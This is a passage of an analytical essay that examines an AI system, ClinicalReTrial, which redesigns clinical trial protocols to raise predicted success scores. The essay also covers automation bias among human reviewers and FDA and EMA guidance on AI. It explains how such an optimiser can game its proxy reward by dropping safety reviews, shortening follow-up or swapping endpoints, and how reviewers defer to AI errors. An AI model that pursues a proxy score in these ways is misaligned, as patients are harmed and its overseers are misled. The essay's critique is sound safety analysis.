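HINT is imperfect and uses the same kinds of trial data as Xing and colleagues' own predictors. They therefore rely on the direction and rough size of the change in HINT's scores, and say the comparison doesn't establish a clinical benefit.

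### Does a higher score mean less harm?

Even a much more accurate success predictor might not protect patients. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A success label records whether a trial finished or met its main outcome, not how many patients it harmed.
2. A trial that stops early to protect patients counts as a failure.
3. An edit can therefore raise the chance of success without reducing harm, and may even increase it.

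The first premise is true of the labels in HINT and TrialBench, although some successes contain information about safety. In many phase 1 trials, the main outcome is how well patients tolerate the drug, so success suggests that the tested doses caused limited harm. In later phases, the main outcome is usually whether the drug works.

The second premise follows from Chen and colleagues' instructions to ChatGPT, in which the safety category covers "any harm to participants that led to stopping the trial". Under these instructions, harm that did not stop a trial does not make the trial a failure.

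Suppose a drug seriously injures 10% of the patients who take it, and a trial plans to give it to 200 people. An independent committee reviews the results after the first 100 and has a 60% chance of recognizing the danger and stopping the trial. If nothing else can make the trial fail, removing the review has these effects:

| Design | Chance of success | Average number seriously injured |
|---|---|---|
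| With the review | 40% | 14 |
| Without the review | 100% | 20 |

With the review, there is a 60% chance of ten injuries and a 40% chance of 20, for an average of 14. Removing the review raises the chance of success by 60 percentage points but injures six more people on average, so a perfect predictor of success would give the more dangerous design a higher score.

A defender of the score could reply that trials usually stop for safety because they have injured people, so fewer safety stops should mean fewer injuries. This argument is good for some edits. If an edit halves the dose and leaves the monitoring unchanged, a lower chance of a safety stop probably reflects less harm. Trial success also has ethical value, because patients in a trial that never recruits enough people take risks without helping to produce a useful answer.

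But the reply holds only if the edited trial is just as likely to detect harm, and ClinicalReTrial's edits can change that. A diabetes trial of liraglutide had failed because of enrolment problems, and the sponsor's next trial measured results at 26 weeks instead of following patients for up to 260. The enrolment predictor gave that change a reward of 0.029 and ClinicalReTrial's own proposal for shorter milestones 0.031. A shorter trial is easier to complete, but it can't reveal harm that takes a year to appear. The sponsor's change was reasonable because doctors were already prescribing liraglutide by then, but the same edit to a trial of a new drug could leave a serious danger undetected.

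The system's prompts include a sample answer that proposes a small trial of 20 to 30 people after a safety failure. If a drug seriously injures one patient in 20, there is a 28% chance that no one in a trial of 25 will be seriously injured. A small trial has the advantage of exposing fewer people to the risk, but each person's risk is the same, and a larger trial may follow because the small one looked safe.

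The reply also doesn't apply to the enrolment and efficacy predictors, because neither was trained on trials that stopped for safety. This may help explain why the highest-reward edit in the stannsoporfin case, which was an enrolment failure, admitted newborns taking QT-prolonging drugs.

### A drug that met its target and raised deaths

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) shows how different success and safety can be. After a heart attack, people with frequent extra heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppress these beats, and in the 1980s many doctors prescribed them, reasonably believing that this would prevent deaths. The extra beats were a surrogate outcome, a measurement researchers use in place of the result that matters to patients.

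The CAST investigators first gave heart-attack survivors a drug and checked whether it suppressed their extra heartbeats. They then randomized only the patients who responded, giving them either the drug or a placebo, so everyone in the main comparison had already met the surrogate target. The final figures for encainide and flecainide, published in 1991, cover an average of ten months of follow-up.

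| | Encainide or flecainide | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 755 | 743 |
| Deaths from any cause | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |
| Deaths from abnormal heart rhythms | 43 (5.7%) | 16 (2.2%) |

The drugs caused about one extra death for every 21 patients treated. The investigators stopped giving them in April 1989.

A trial of these drugs with suppression of extra beats as its main outcome would have counted as a success under Fu and colleagues' definition. A predictor that gave it a high score would have been correct, but the score would not have warned anyone of the harm to patients. CAST would count as a failure under TrialBench's rules because it stopped for safety reasons, yet its results gave doctors a strong reason to stop prescribing the drugs to such patients.

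ClinicalReTrial can also change a trial's main outcome. After a trial finds no effect, the system's strategy is to switch to a more "feasible endpoint". In the case of a nasal form of the sedating painkiller dexmedetomidine, the system had rated the original outcome, pain relief over 48 hours, as appropriate. But its highest-reward edit, at +0.055, replaced that outcome, and the suggested replacements included pain relief over 24 hours. In a heart trial, changing the main outcome from deaths to extra heartbeats might raise the score in the same way, and would remove the measurement that revealed the danger in CAST.

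### Why the highest score is usually too high

A system that searches for the highest score tends to choose protocols whose scores the predictor has overestimated. Suppose none of the edited protocols is better than the original, and the predictor's errors are independent and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.02. The largest apparent gain then grows with the number of protocols tried.

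| Protocols tried | Average gain of the highest-scoring one | True gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.031 | 0 |
| 100 | 0.050 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 0.065 | 0 |

With 1,000 worthless protocols, the best one would appear to gain almost as much as the average gain of 0.074 that Xing and colleagues report. Some of their edits probably do help, and this example doesn't show that all their gains are errors. The figure of 0.02 is invented, and similar protocols will share many of their errors, which reduces the effect.

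When edits differ in their true value, selection still exaggerates the gain. If true gains and errors are independent, average zero and follow bell curves, the share of an apparent gain that is real, on average, is:

(variance of true gains) / (variance of true gains + variance of errors)

Half of the winner's apparent gain is real if the errors and the true gains have equal variance, but only a fifth is real if the errors have twice the standard deviation of the true gains.

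ClinicalReTrial's feedback may make the problem worse, because an error that raises one edit's score can influence what the Generator writes in the next round. Xing and colleagues recognize that prediction errors could produce "false improvement signals" and suggest that the Validator and repeated refinement reduce the risk. But the Validator's accuracy is unmeasured, and refinement that follows the same faulty score can reinforce its errors.

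Some published details suggest that the predictors respond to wording with no medical meaning. In one example, Xing and colleagues removed each line of a trial's inclusion criteria and measured how much the prediction changed. The heading "Inclusion Criteria:" accounted for 3% of the total change, compared with 7% for the age limits. In a kidney-disease trial, seven of ClinicalReTrial's 13 edits altered headings or introductory text. Five of the seven earned rewards of 0.001 or less, which is about right for such changes, but the other two evidently earned more.

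The score can also undervalue useful edits. When redesigning the brivaracetam epilepsy trial, the system proposed requiring at least four seizures a month, much as the sponsor did in its successful trial. Researchers can't measure a reduction if patients have too few seizures at the start. The predictor gave the edit a reward of 0.001, the lowest of the seven.

A predictor's errors are likely to be largest for protocols unlike any in its training data. Those data contain trials that sponsors planned and that normally needed approval from an ethics committee. The predictor has few or no examples of what happens when a trial drops an exclusion criterion that every responsible sponsor would keep, because such trials rarely take place. An AI system can propose such a trial in seconds, and the predictor will still give it a score.

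### Correlation in past trials

A predictor can also be right about past trials and wrong about the effect of editing a trial's design. For example, *A novel language model for predicting serious adverse event results* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) covers 11,542 two-group trials and records whether more patients had serious adverse events in the experimental group. A serious adverse event is one that causes death, a stay in hospital, lasting disability or similar harm, whether or not the drug was to blame. The odds of more patients having these events in the experimental group were 1.67 times as high in trials with a data monitoring committee, the independent group that watches for harm.

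Sponsors are more likely to appoint a committee when a drug is risky or the patients are very ill, so the committees almost certainly did not cause the harm. Suppose 80 of 100 trials of risky drugs have a committee, compared with 20 of 100 trials of mild drugs.

| | With a committee | Without a committee |
|---|---|---|
| Risky drugs: trials with excess harm | 32 of 80 (40%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| Mild drugs: trials with excess harm | 1 of 20 (5%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |
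| All trials with excess harm | 33 of 100 (33%) | 18 of 100 (18%) |

In this example, committees reduce harm for both kinds of drug, but trials with committees have almost twice as much harm overall. A predictor given only whether a trial has a committee will correctly forecast more harm in trials that have one, so a system that used it to choose edits would delete the committee.

More information about the drug would help, but developers can never be sure that a predictor trained on past trials accounts for every reason behind a sponsor's choices. ClinicalReTrial's reward has the same weakness because it measures how the score changes when the text changes. Developers can interpret that change as the effect of the edit on the trial only if the predictor has learned causes rather than associations.

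Pairs of trials that differ by one edit would be better evidence, especially if hospitals were randomly assigned to a version. Sponsors rarely run such experiments. The pairs in Xing and colleagues' case studies usually differ in several ways, so even a successful redesign doesn't show which change was responsible.

### Predicting harm directly

Developers could instead train a model to predict how many patients a protocol would injure. To be useful for judging edits, it would need:

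- counts of patients with each kind of serious harm, along with the dose, the time to harm and the number of patients exposed;
- a comparison group, because seriously ill patients often have adverse events whatever treatment they get;
- results from trials that stopped early, adjusted for their shorter follow-up;
- the drug's earlier results in animals and people;
- a test of whether a predicted 5% risk really means about five injuries per 100 patients, including among newly eligible groups.

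A prediction of trial success can leave out the drug's earlier results. In *Statistical NLP for Optimization of Clinical Trial Success Prediction in Pharmaceutical R&D*, Doane (2025) used registry text to build a model that predicts the success of neuroscience trials, with a ROC-AUC of 0.74. Doane points out that the model can't directly account for a drug's safety in previous trials, whereas a panel of experts can.

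Existing harm predictors meet only some of these requirements. According to the review *Artificial intelligence for clinical trial design, conduct, and analysis*, the PrOCTOR model predicts toxicity from a drug's chemistry and biological target, with an AUC of 0.83. That could help a sponsor choose between drugs, but a model that uses only information about the drug will make the same prediction before and after a change to the dose or the eligibility criteria.

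One task in TrialBench, by Chen and colleagues, uses a trial's design to predict whether the trial will have serious adverse events. Their model's ROC-AUC was between 0.80 and 0.87 for phases 1 to 3. But the label is only yes or no, so it depends heavily on the trial's size. If each patient has a 1% risk, the chance of at least one event is 18% in a trial of 20 people and over 99% in a trial of 500. A system that tried to lower the predicted risk could therefore propose enrolling fewer patients, without making any of them safer.

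Hu and colleagues came closer to a useful measure by comparing the experimental and control groups. They took the registry entries of two-group trials, which sponsors are supposed to file before enrolment begins, and split them into overlapping chunks that a medical language model could process. Their best model had an AUC of 0.776 for predicting whether the experimental group would have a higher rate of serious adverse events. A simpler model that used only basic facts, such as the trial's phase and number of patients, reached 0.693. The text therefore improved the prediction, but much of the predictive power came from basic facts rather than the finer details of the protocol.

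The label is also crude. If three of 100 patients on the drug and two of 100 on placebo have a serious event, the drug counts as more harmful, although the difference could easily be chance. Hu and colleagues considered counting only statistically significant differences, but most trials had none, which left too few examples of harm to train the model properly.

A second model predicted the share of patients in the control group who would have serious adverse events, and was wrong by 14 percentage points on average. If the true rate were 10%, an error of that size could mean a prediction of 24%. No sponsor could use this model to check that an edit kept the risk below 5%. Hu and colleagues agree that it is unlikely to be accurate enough for immediate use. The control group's rate also excludes the effect of the experimental drug, which a safety check most needs to estimate.

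Hu and colleagues propose using such predictions to identify high-risk trials that need closer monitoring, or reported results that look suspiciously mild. Both uses are sensible even if the model is imperfect, because a false alarm takes some of a reviewer's time and the other checks remain in place if the model misses a risk. Using the predictions to choose edits to a protocol would be riskier, because the search would tend to select protocols whose harm the model had underestimated.

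If a reliable harm predictor existed, a sponsor could use it to set a limit on risk before comparing chances of success. Suppose protocol A has a predicted success of 0.62 and an estimated 4% risk of serious harm, with an upper bound of 9%. Protocol B has a predicted success of 0.58 and a 3% risk, with an upper bound of 5%. A sponsor that accepts an upper bound of at most 6% would choose B, however much higher A's predicted success was. For a drug that few people have taken, the upper bound might exceed the limit for every protocol, and the sponsor would then need more evidence about the drug before choosing one.

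## Human review and monitoring once patients are dosed

Even a redesigned protocol with a high predicted chance of success needs approval from several groups of people before anyone takes the drug. Once dosing starts, others watch for harm and can slow or stop the trial. People can catch errors that an automated screen misses, but they catch fewer when an AI system has already given them the wrong answer.

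### What each reviewer sees and can stop

| Reviewer | What they see | What they can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsor's physicians, pharmacologists and statisticians | All the sponsor's data, and each AI edit if the software displays it | Any edit, before it leaves the company |
| Regulator | The protocol and the animal, laboratory and earlier human results | The trial, before or after it starts |
| Ethics committee | The protocol, the consent form and the sponsor's summary of the drug | The trial at the sites it oversees |
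| Data monitoring board | Results from enrolled patients, usually split by treatment group | Nothing directly, because it advises the sponsor |

The sponsor's staff have the best chance of catching a bad edit because they can compare the old and new versions line by line. The regulator and the ethics committee normally receive a finished protocol. If the sponsor submits it as a new trial, they may have to search older documents to learn that an earlier version excluded patients with weak kidneys. US trial regulations contain no general requirement to disclose which passages an AI system wrote.

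The FDA can put a phase 1 trial on hold if it would expose people to unreasonable risk, or if the sponsor has not supplied enough information to judge the risk. The second reason is often the stronger one for questioning a relaxed exclusion criterion, because earlier trials collected no data on the newly eligible patients.

In June, the FDA (2026) proposed a program in which research institutions would help companies prepare applications for first-in-human trials, with the aim of "minimizing the need for clinical holds". The FDA (2026) launched it as a pilot in September. FDA staff will review parts of an application as they become ready, before the usual 30-day review begins, which could expose a bad dose calculation earlier. But fewer holds would be hard to interpret, because they could result from either better applications or less demanding reviewers.

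FDA staff also use a language-model tool, Elsa, for tasks such as writing and summarizing reports (Bilodeau, 2026, *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*). If a reviewer relied on a summary that left out a relaxed exclusion criterion, the FDA's check could fail in the same way as the sponsor's.

A US ethics committee has at least five members, including one whose main concerns are not scientific and one with no other tie to the institution. Such a group is well suited to judge whether a consent form is honest, but is unlikely to recalculate a drug's level in the blood. The committee must review an ongoing trial at least once a year and can suspend its approval if patients suffer unexpected serious harm.

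Errors can also enter after the protocol is approved, when staff set up the software that runs the trial. *Emerging Programs AI Workgroup Meeting #5* (2025) summarizes a discussion held by the Clinical Trials Transformation Initiative (CTTI), a partnership founded by Duke University and the FDA. Lindus Health, a company that runs trials, described AI agents that turn written rules into settings for its trial software. Small differences in phrasing can make the agents interpret the same rule differently, so Lindus confines them to a test environment and has a person review their work before the trial uses it. The participants called human review "non-negotiable", but their agreement is not evidence that reviewers catch the errors.

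### How well people catch an AI's mistakes

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation despite evidence against it. No published experiment appears to have measured it in people who review trial protocols. The closest evidence comes from studies of doctors making diagnoses.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomized trial in Pakistan between June and August 2025. The 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. They worked through six invented cases and could consult GPT-4o, which about 70% did. One group received error-free suggestions, and the researchers inserted serious errors into some of the other group's suggestions.

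The group that received flawed advice scored significantly lower. Patel, who writes a newsletter on healthcare AI, reports average scores of 73.3% with flawed advice and 84.9% with error-free advice. The errors appeared in only three of the six cases, so if they affected only those cases, scores there fell by about 23 percentage points. The physicians had training and were free to ignore the AI, two conditions that sponsors might hope would protect their own reviewers.

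A study of 27 radiologists found a larger effect, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's influence on clinical reasoning. The radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
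|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Both experiments compared bad advice with good advice, so the benefit of good advice may explain part of each gap. The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals that included a baseline, and wrong AI recommendations pushed their accuracy significantly below it. The review also reports that people defer to an AI more when its answer is harder to check, and that showing them the AI's reasons does not consistently help and can increase their trust in wrong answers.

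Those findings are worrying for protocol review because a pharmacologist can't look up how an experimental drug affects patients whom every earlier trial excluded, whereas a radiologist can look at the mammogram again. If pharmacologists performed like the very experienced radiologists, they would catch only four or five of every ten unsafe edits that a screen had wrongly approved. The real figure could be higher or lower, since rating an image and reviewing a protocol are different tasks.

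Good AI advice does not always improve a doctor's work. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians diagnosed written cases. The median score was 76% for those with access to a language model and 74% for those without, a difference that could easily be chance. The model working alone scored 16 percentage points above the physicians who didn't have it. A sponsor therefore can't predict how well a reviewer and an AI will perform together from how well each performs alone.

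Sponsors can reduce the danger by having reviewers record their own decision before they see the screen's decision. This is practical for a single redesign. ClinicalReTrial proposed eleven edits to the stannsoporfin trial, few enough for a clinician to examine one by one. Sponsors can also slip edits known to be unsafe into the reviewers' work and count how many they catch, as long as someone removes those edits before the protocol goes any further.

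### The FDA's draft guidance on AI models

Protocol reviewers judge the trial but not the software that designed it. The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance covers AI models whose output supports decisions about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality, and it sets out seven steps for assessing them.

1. Define the question that the model will help to answer.
2. Define the context of use, which covers the model's exact job and any other evidence that people will use alongside it.
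3. Assess the model risk.
4. Plan how to show that the model's output is credible for that job.
5. Carry out the plan.
6. Record the results and any departures from the plan.
7. Decide whether the model is adequate for the job.

Model risk combines how much weight the model's output carries relative to other evidence (its influence) with how serious a wrong decision would be (the consequence). The FDA places the two ratings on a grid and doesn't assign them numbers, so "influence times consequence" is only an informal description.

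The FDA illustrates this with a hypothetical Drug A, which can cause a life-threatening reaction. In earlier trials, every participant stayed in hospital for 24 hours after dosing. The sponsor now wants to use a model to predict each person's risk from their initial characteristics and laboratory results, and to send low-risk participants home. The model alone would decide, so its influence is high. Someone wrongly sent home could have the reaction far from treatment, so the consequence of an error is also high. The FDA therefore rates the model risk as high.

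In a second example, a model checks how full the vials of a drug are. An error could also be serious, but staff independently measure a sample from every batch. This lowers the model's influence, so the FDA rates the risk as medium.

Both examples end at step 3, and the FDA sets no maximum error rate for any level of risk. Suppose 200 people take Drug A, ten of them would have the reaction, and the model labels one of those ten as low risk. The model has caught 90% of the cases, but the person it missed has a life-threatening reaction at home. Whether a 10% miss rate is acceptable would depend on safeguards such as a nurse's visit that evening.

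### Applying the steps to a relaxed exclusion

Suppose an AI system proposes lowering the minimum kidney function for the blood-pressure tablet from 60 to 45 mL per minute, and a language-model judge accepts the edit. The question is whether patients with kidney function of 45 to 59 mL per minute can take the planned dose at an acceptable risk. The judge's role, or context of use, is to read the edit and the retrieved passages and decide whether the edit goes into the protocol.

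An error could cause kidney failure, so the consequence is high. If nobody else examines the edit, the judge's influence is also high, and so is the model risk. If the sponsor also measures the drug's level in a few people with reduced kidney function, the influence falls and the risk might drop to medium, as it did for the vials. A pharmacologist's signature lowers the judge's influence only if the pharmacologist reaches an independent view, which the experiments on automation bias suggest often won't happen.

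For step 4, the FDA wants tests on data that the developers did not use to build the model, with a confidence interval for every result. If a person reviews the model's output, sponsors should test "the performance of the human-AI team" and not just the model. The pharmacologists in this test would therefore see the judge's verdicts, including the wrong ones. Suppose the judge accepts 20 of 200 unsafe edits and the pharmacologists catch 12 of those 20. The team then misses eight of the 200, or 4%, with a 95% upper bound of about 7%.

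In step 7, the sponsor or the FDA might decide that this is not good enough. The FDA lists five possible responses: add other evidence, strengthen the tests or the model's data, add controls such as extra blood tests, change the modelling approach, or reject or revise the planned use.

Some of the FDA's requests are difficult to meet with a general language model. For example, the FDA asks developers who start from a pre-trained model to specify the data used to pre-train it. A sponsor that uses a commercial model will usually not have that information, so it would have to support its case mainly with test results.

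It is also unclear whether the guidance would cover such a judge. The FDA excludes drug discovery, as well as internal work such as drafting a submission if that work does not affect patient safety or the reliability of results. Relaxing a kidney exclusion plainly affects safety, but a sponsor could argue that the judge only helped it choose a proposal and that the evidence it gave the FDA came from pharmacologists. The FDA encourages sponsors who are unsure to ask. A footnote excludes the protection of human subjects from the guidance because other regulations cover it.

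The draft is not binding, and even a final version would contain only recommendations. The FDA's web page *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development* still listed it as a draft in mid-2026, and no final version appears to have followed. Bilodeau reports that the agency's commissioner and its chief AI officer have both left. She quotes Tala Fakhouri, a contact listed in the draft, as saying that it is unclear who now leads the FDA's work on AI. In November, the FDA (2026) called a regulatory framework for AI "a key priority".

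### Europe and the shared protocol template

In a 2024 reflection paper, the EMA, like the FDA, called for closer scrutiny where the stakes are higher. It uses the term "high patient risk" for AI that affects patients' safety and "high regulatory impact" for AI that strongly affects a regulator's decision. A system that relaxes exclusion criteria could fall into both groups. The paper's advice is not legally binding. In January 2026, the FDA and the EMA jointly published ten principles for AI in drug development, which are also voluntary.

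The EU's Clinical Trials Regulation is binding and requires a sponsor to get authorization, including a favourable ethics review, in each EU country where the trial will run. The sponsor also needs authorization for any change that could substantially affect patients' safety, unless it must act at once to protect them. This requirement for changes is stricter than the US rule, which lets sponsors act on an amendment before the FDA replies. The EU's AI Act exempts systems built and used solely for scientific research, so it may not apply to a protocol-writing tool.

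If the old and new versions of a protocol both use ICH's M11 template, which became final in 2025, software can compare the same data fields and list every changed dose, age limit and blood test. Reviewers are then less likely to miss an edit in a 150-page document. But M11 covers the layout of a protocol, so a protocol that follows it perfectly can still specify a fatal dose.

### The FDA's pilot for early-phase trials

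FDA's *AI-Enabled Optimization of Early-Phase Clinical Trials Pilot Program* (2026), a request for comments issued in April, proposes testing AI in early trials. Possible uses include choosing doses, monitoring safety and supporting "go/no-go" decisions. The FDA's example of such a decision is whether a phase 1 trial may proceed, so AI could influence the review meant to catch an AI's errors.

The FDA asks how to measure the time it takes to detect and respond to signs of harm, and how AI affects the rate of adverse events. Those are useful measures of safety. It also asks how to measure agreement between AI-supported and traditional decisions, which is less informative because human reviewers and the AI could both approve the same dangerous protocol.

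RAPS's *FDA asked to clarify AI pilot objectives for early-phase clinical trials* reports that companies and academics asked the FDA to clarify the aims of its AI pilot and to set up a governance structure with specific measures and goals. The FDA had planned to choose participants in August 2026. The pilot will apply the considerations in the draft guidance, but sponsors would join voluntarily.

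For an AI system that edits protocols, the rules with legal force apply to the trial, while the documents about the model are advisory.

| Rule or document | What it covers | Is it binding? |
|---|---|---|
| US trial regulations | Protocol, consent and reports of harm | Yes |
| EU Clinical Trials Regulation | Protocol, consent and reports of harm | Yes |
| ICH M11 | Layout and data fields of the protocol | No, but regulators can adopt it |
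| FDA draft guidance | AI model | No |
| EMA reflection paper | AI model | No |
| FDA and EMA joint principles | AI model and how developers build it | No |
| FDA early-phase pilot | AI tools in the trials that join | Voluntary |

A sponsor can therefore comply with the law without ever measuring how many unsafe edits its screen accepts.

### Staggered dosing

Once a trial starts, the simplest protection is staggered dosing, in which one or two people receive a new dose first and staff wait before treating the rest of the group. The EMA recommends this for first-in-human trials. In the TGN1412 trial, where infusions started ten minutes apart, a one-day wait after the first man would almost certainly have spared the other five.

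Staggering patients' first doses works best for harm that is fast and common. If a reaction affects one person in ten, the first patient has only a 10% chance of having it. The wait between patients also has to be long enough. If harm appears on the fifth day of dosing and a new patient starts each day, four others will have started by the time the first falls ill.

Staff also have to act on what they see. The pain drug BIA 10-2474 killed a volunteer in a trial in France. He went to hospital on the evening of his fifth day of dosing, and the clinic gave the other five men in his group their next dose the following morning. French health inspectors later criticized the clinic for not finding out about his condition first.

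If an AI system proposes a shorter wait, a screen should compare it with how quickly the drug acts and how long it stays in the body.

### Stopping rules

A stopping rule states in advance how much harm will halt a trial. Suppose a trial stops if two or more of the first ten patients have a serious toxicity, and the true rate is 20%. The chance that it stops is one minus the chance of no toxicities and the chance of exactly one:

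1 − 0.8¹⁰ − 10 × 0.2 × 0.8⁹ = 62%

So even when the drug seriously harms one patient in five, the trial continues 38% of the time. The table shows how this percentage changes with the true rate of serious harm and the strictness of the rule.

| True rate of serious toxicity | Stop at 1 or more in 10 | Stop at 2 or more in 10 | Stop at 3 or more in 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 9% | 1% |
| 10% | 65% | 26% | 7% |
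| 20% | 89% | 62% | 32% |
| 30% | 97% | 85% | 62% |
| 40% | 99% | 95% | 83% |

Stopping at the first toxicity catches more of the dangerous drugs, but it would also halt 40% of trials in which the true toxicity rate is only 5%. That might be too strict for a cancer drug, but when a drug is given to healthy volunteers, a single serious reaction may be reason enough to stop.

Adding a second review that stops the trial if four or more of the first 20 patients have had a serious toxicity raises the chance of stopping from 62% to 72% when the true rate of serious toxicity is 20%. When the true rate is 5%, the chance of stopping stays at about 9%.

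The rule limits harm even though it often fails. In a trial of 50 patients with a 20% toxicity rate, ten would suffer serious toxicity on average if nothing stopped the trial. A single review after the first ten patients lowers the average to five. But two of those five are among the first ten patients, whom the rule can't protect if they all start treatment before the review.

Stopping rules are weaker still when an edit makes a small high-risk group eligible. Suppose two of the first ten patients are newly eligible and have a 20% risk of serious toxicity, while the other eight have a 2% risk. The rule that stops at two toxicities would halt this trial only about 9% of the time. A separate rule for the newly eligible patients may have to stop the trial at their first serious toxicity because there are so few of them.

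### Monitoring boards and interim reviews

A data monitoring board is independent and usually consists of doctors and a statistician. Patients and their doctors often don't know who is taking the drug, but the board can compare the treatment groups. The comparison matters when patients are already ill. Ten deaths in a heart trial might be normal, but ten on the drug and two on placebo would be alarming. In the CAST trial, the board could see that the heart-rhythm drugs were causing deaths because it could compare them with a placebo.

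The more often a board tests the data, the more likely it is to see a difference that is due to chance. If a drug has no effect on deaths and the board tests for a difference five times at the usual 5% level, it has about a 14% chance of at least one false alarm. Trials therefore often set stricter limits for early reviews. When looking for harm, a board may reasonably accept more false alarms than when looking for benefit, because continuing the trial could injure people.

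US regulations require an independent board to monitor safety only for certain emergency research on patients who can't consent. Many early trials rely on the sponsor's staff and the trial's doctors to review safety, so a redesigned phase 1 or 2 trial may have no independent board.

The FDA is also trying to get trial data sooner. In April 2026, it announced that two cancer trials, AstraZeneca's phase 2 trial and Amgen's phase 1b trial, would report safety signals and outcomes to the agency in real time. The agency had already received and checked signals from AstraZeneca's trial. Faster reports could prevent later injuries if someone acts on them, but they can't prevent the injury that leads to the first report.

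### Harm that monitoring misses

Even a well-run trial can miss rare harms. If a drug kills one patient in 1,000, there is only a 26% chance that a trial giving it to 300 people will include at least one death from it. One death may not be enough for anyone to recognize the drug as the cause, especially if the patient was already seriously ill.

Delayed harm can affect many patients before the first one shows symptoms. Suppose one patient starts treatment each week and the damage appears after 12 weeks. When the first patient falls ill, up to 12 others have already taken the drug. Stopping the drug may not save them if the damage continues after the last dose, as it did with fialuridine. Monitoring also has to include the right tests. Weekly kidney tests would not reveal a heart-rhythm problem, so an edit that admits patients with a new kind of risk should add tests for that risk.

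A start without serious toxicities gives a sponsor only limited evidence that the AI's redesign is safe. If none of the first ten patients has a serious toxicity, the true rate could still be as high as 26%, by the same formula that applies to a screen with no misses. The result also covers only the dose those patients took, how long they took it and the kinds of patients they were. If none of the ten had a kidney function between 45 and 59, the trial has not yet tested the edit that admitted such patients.
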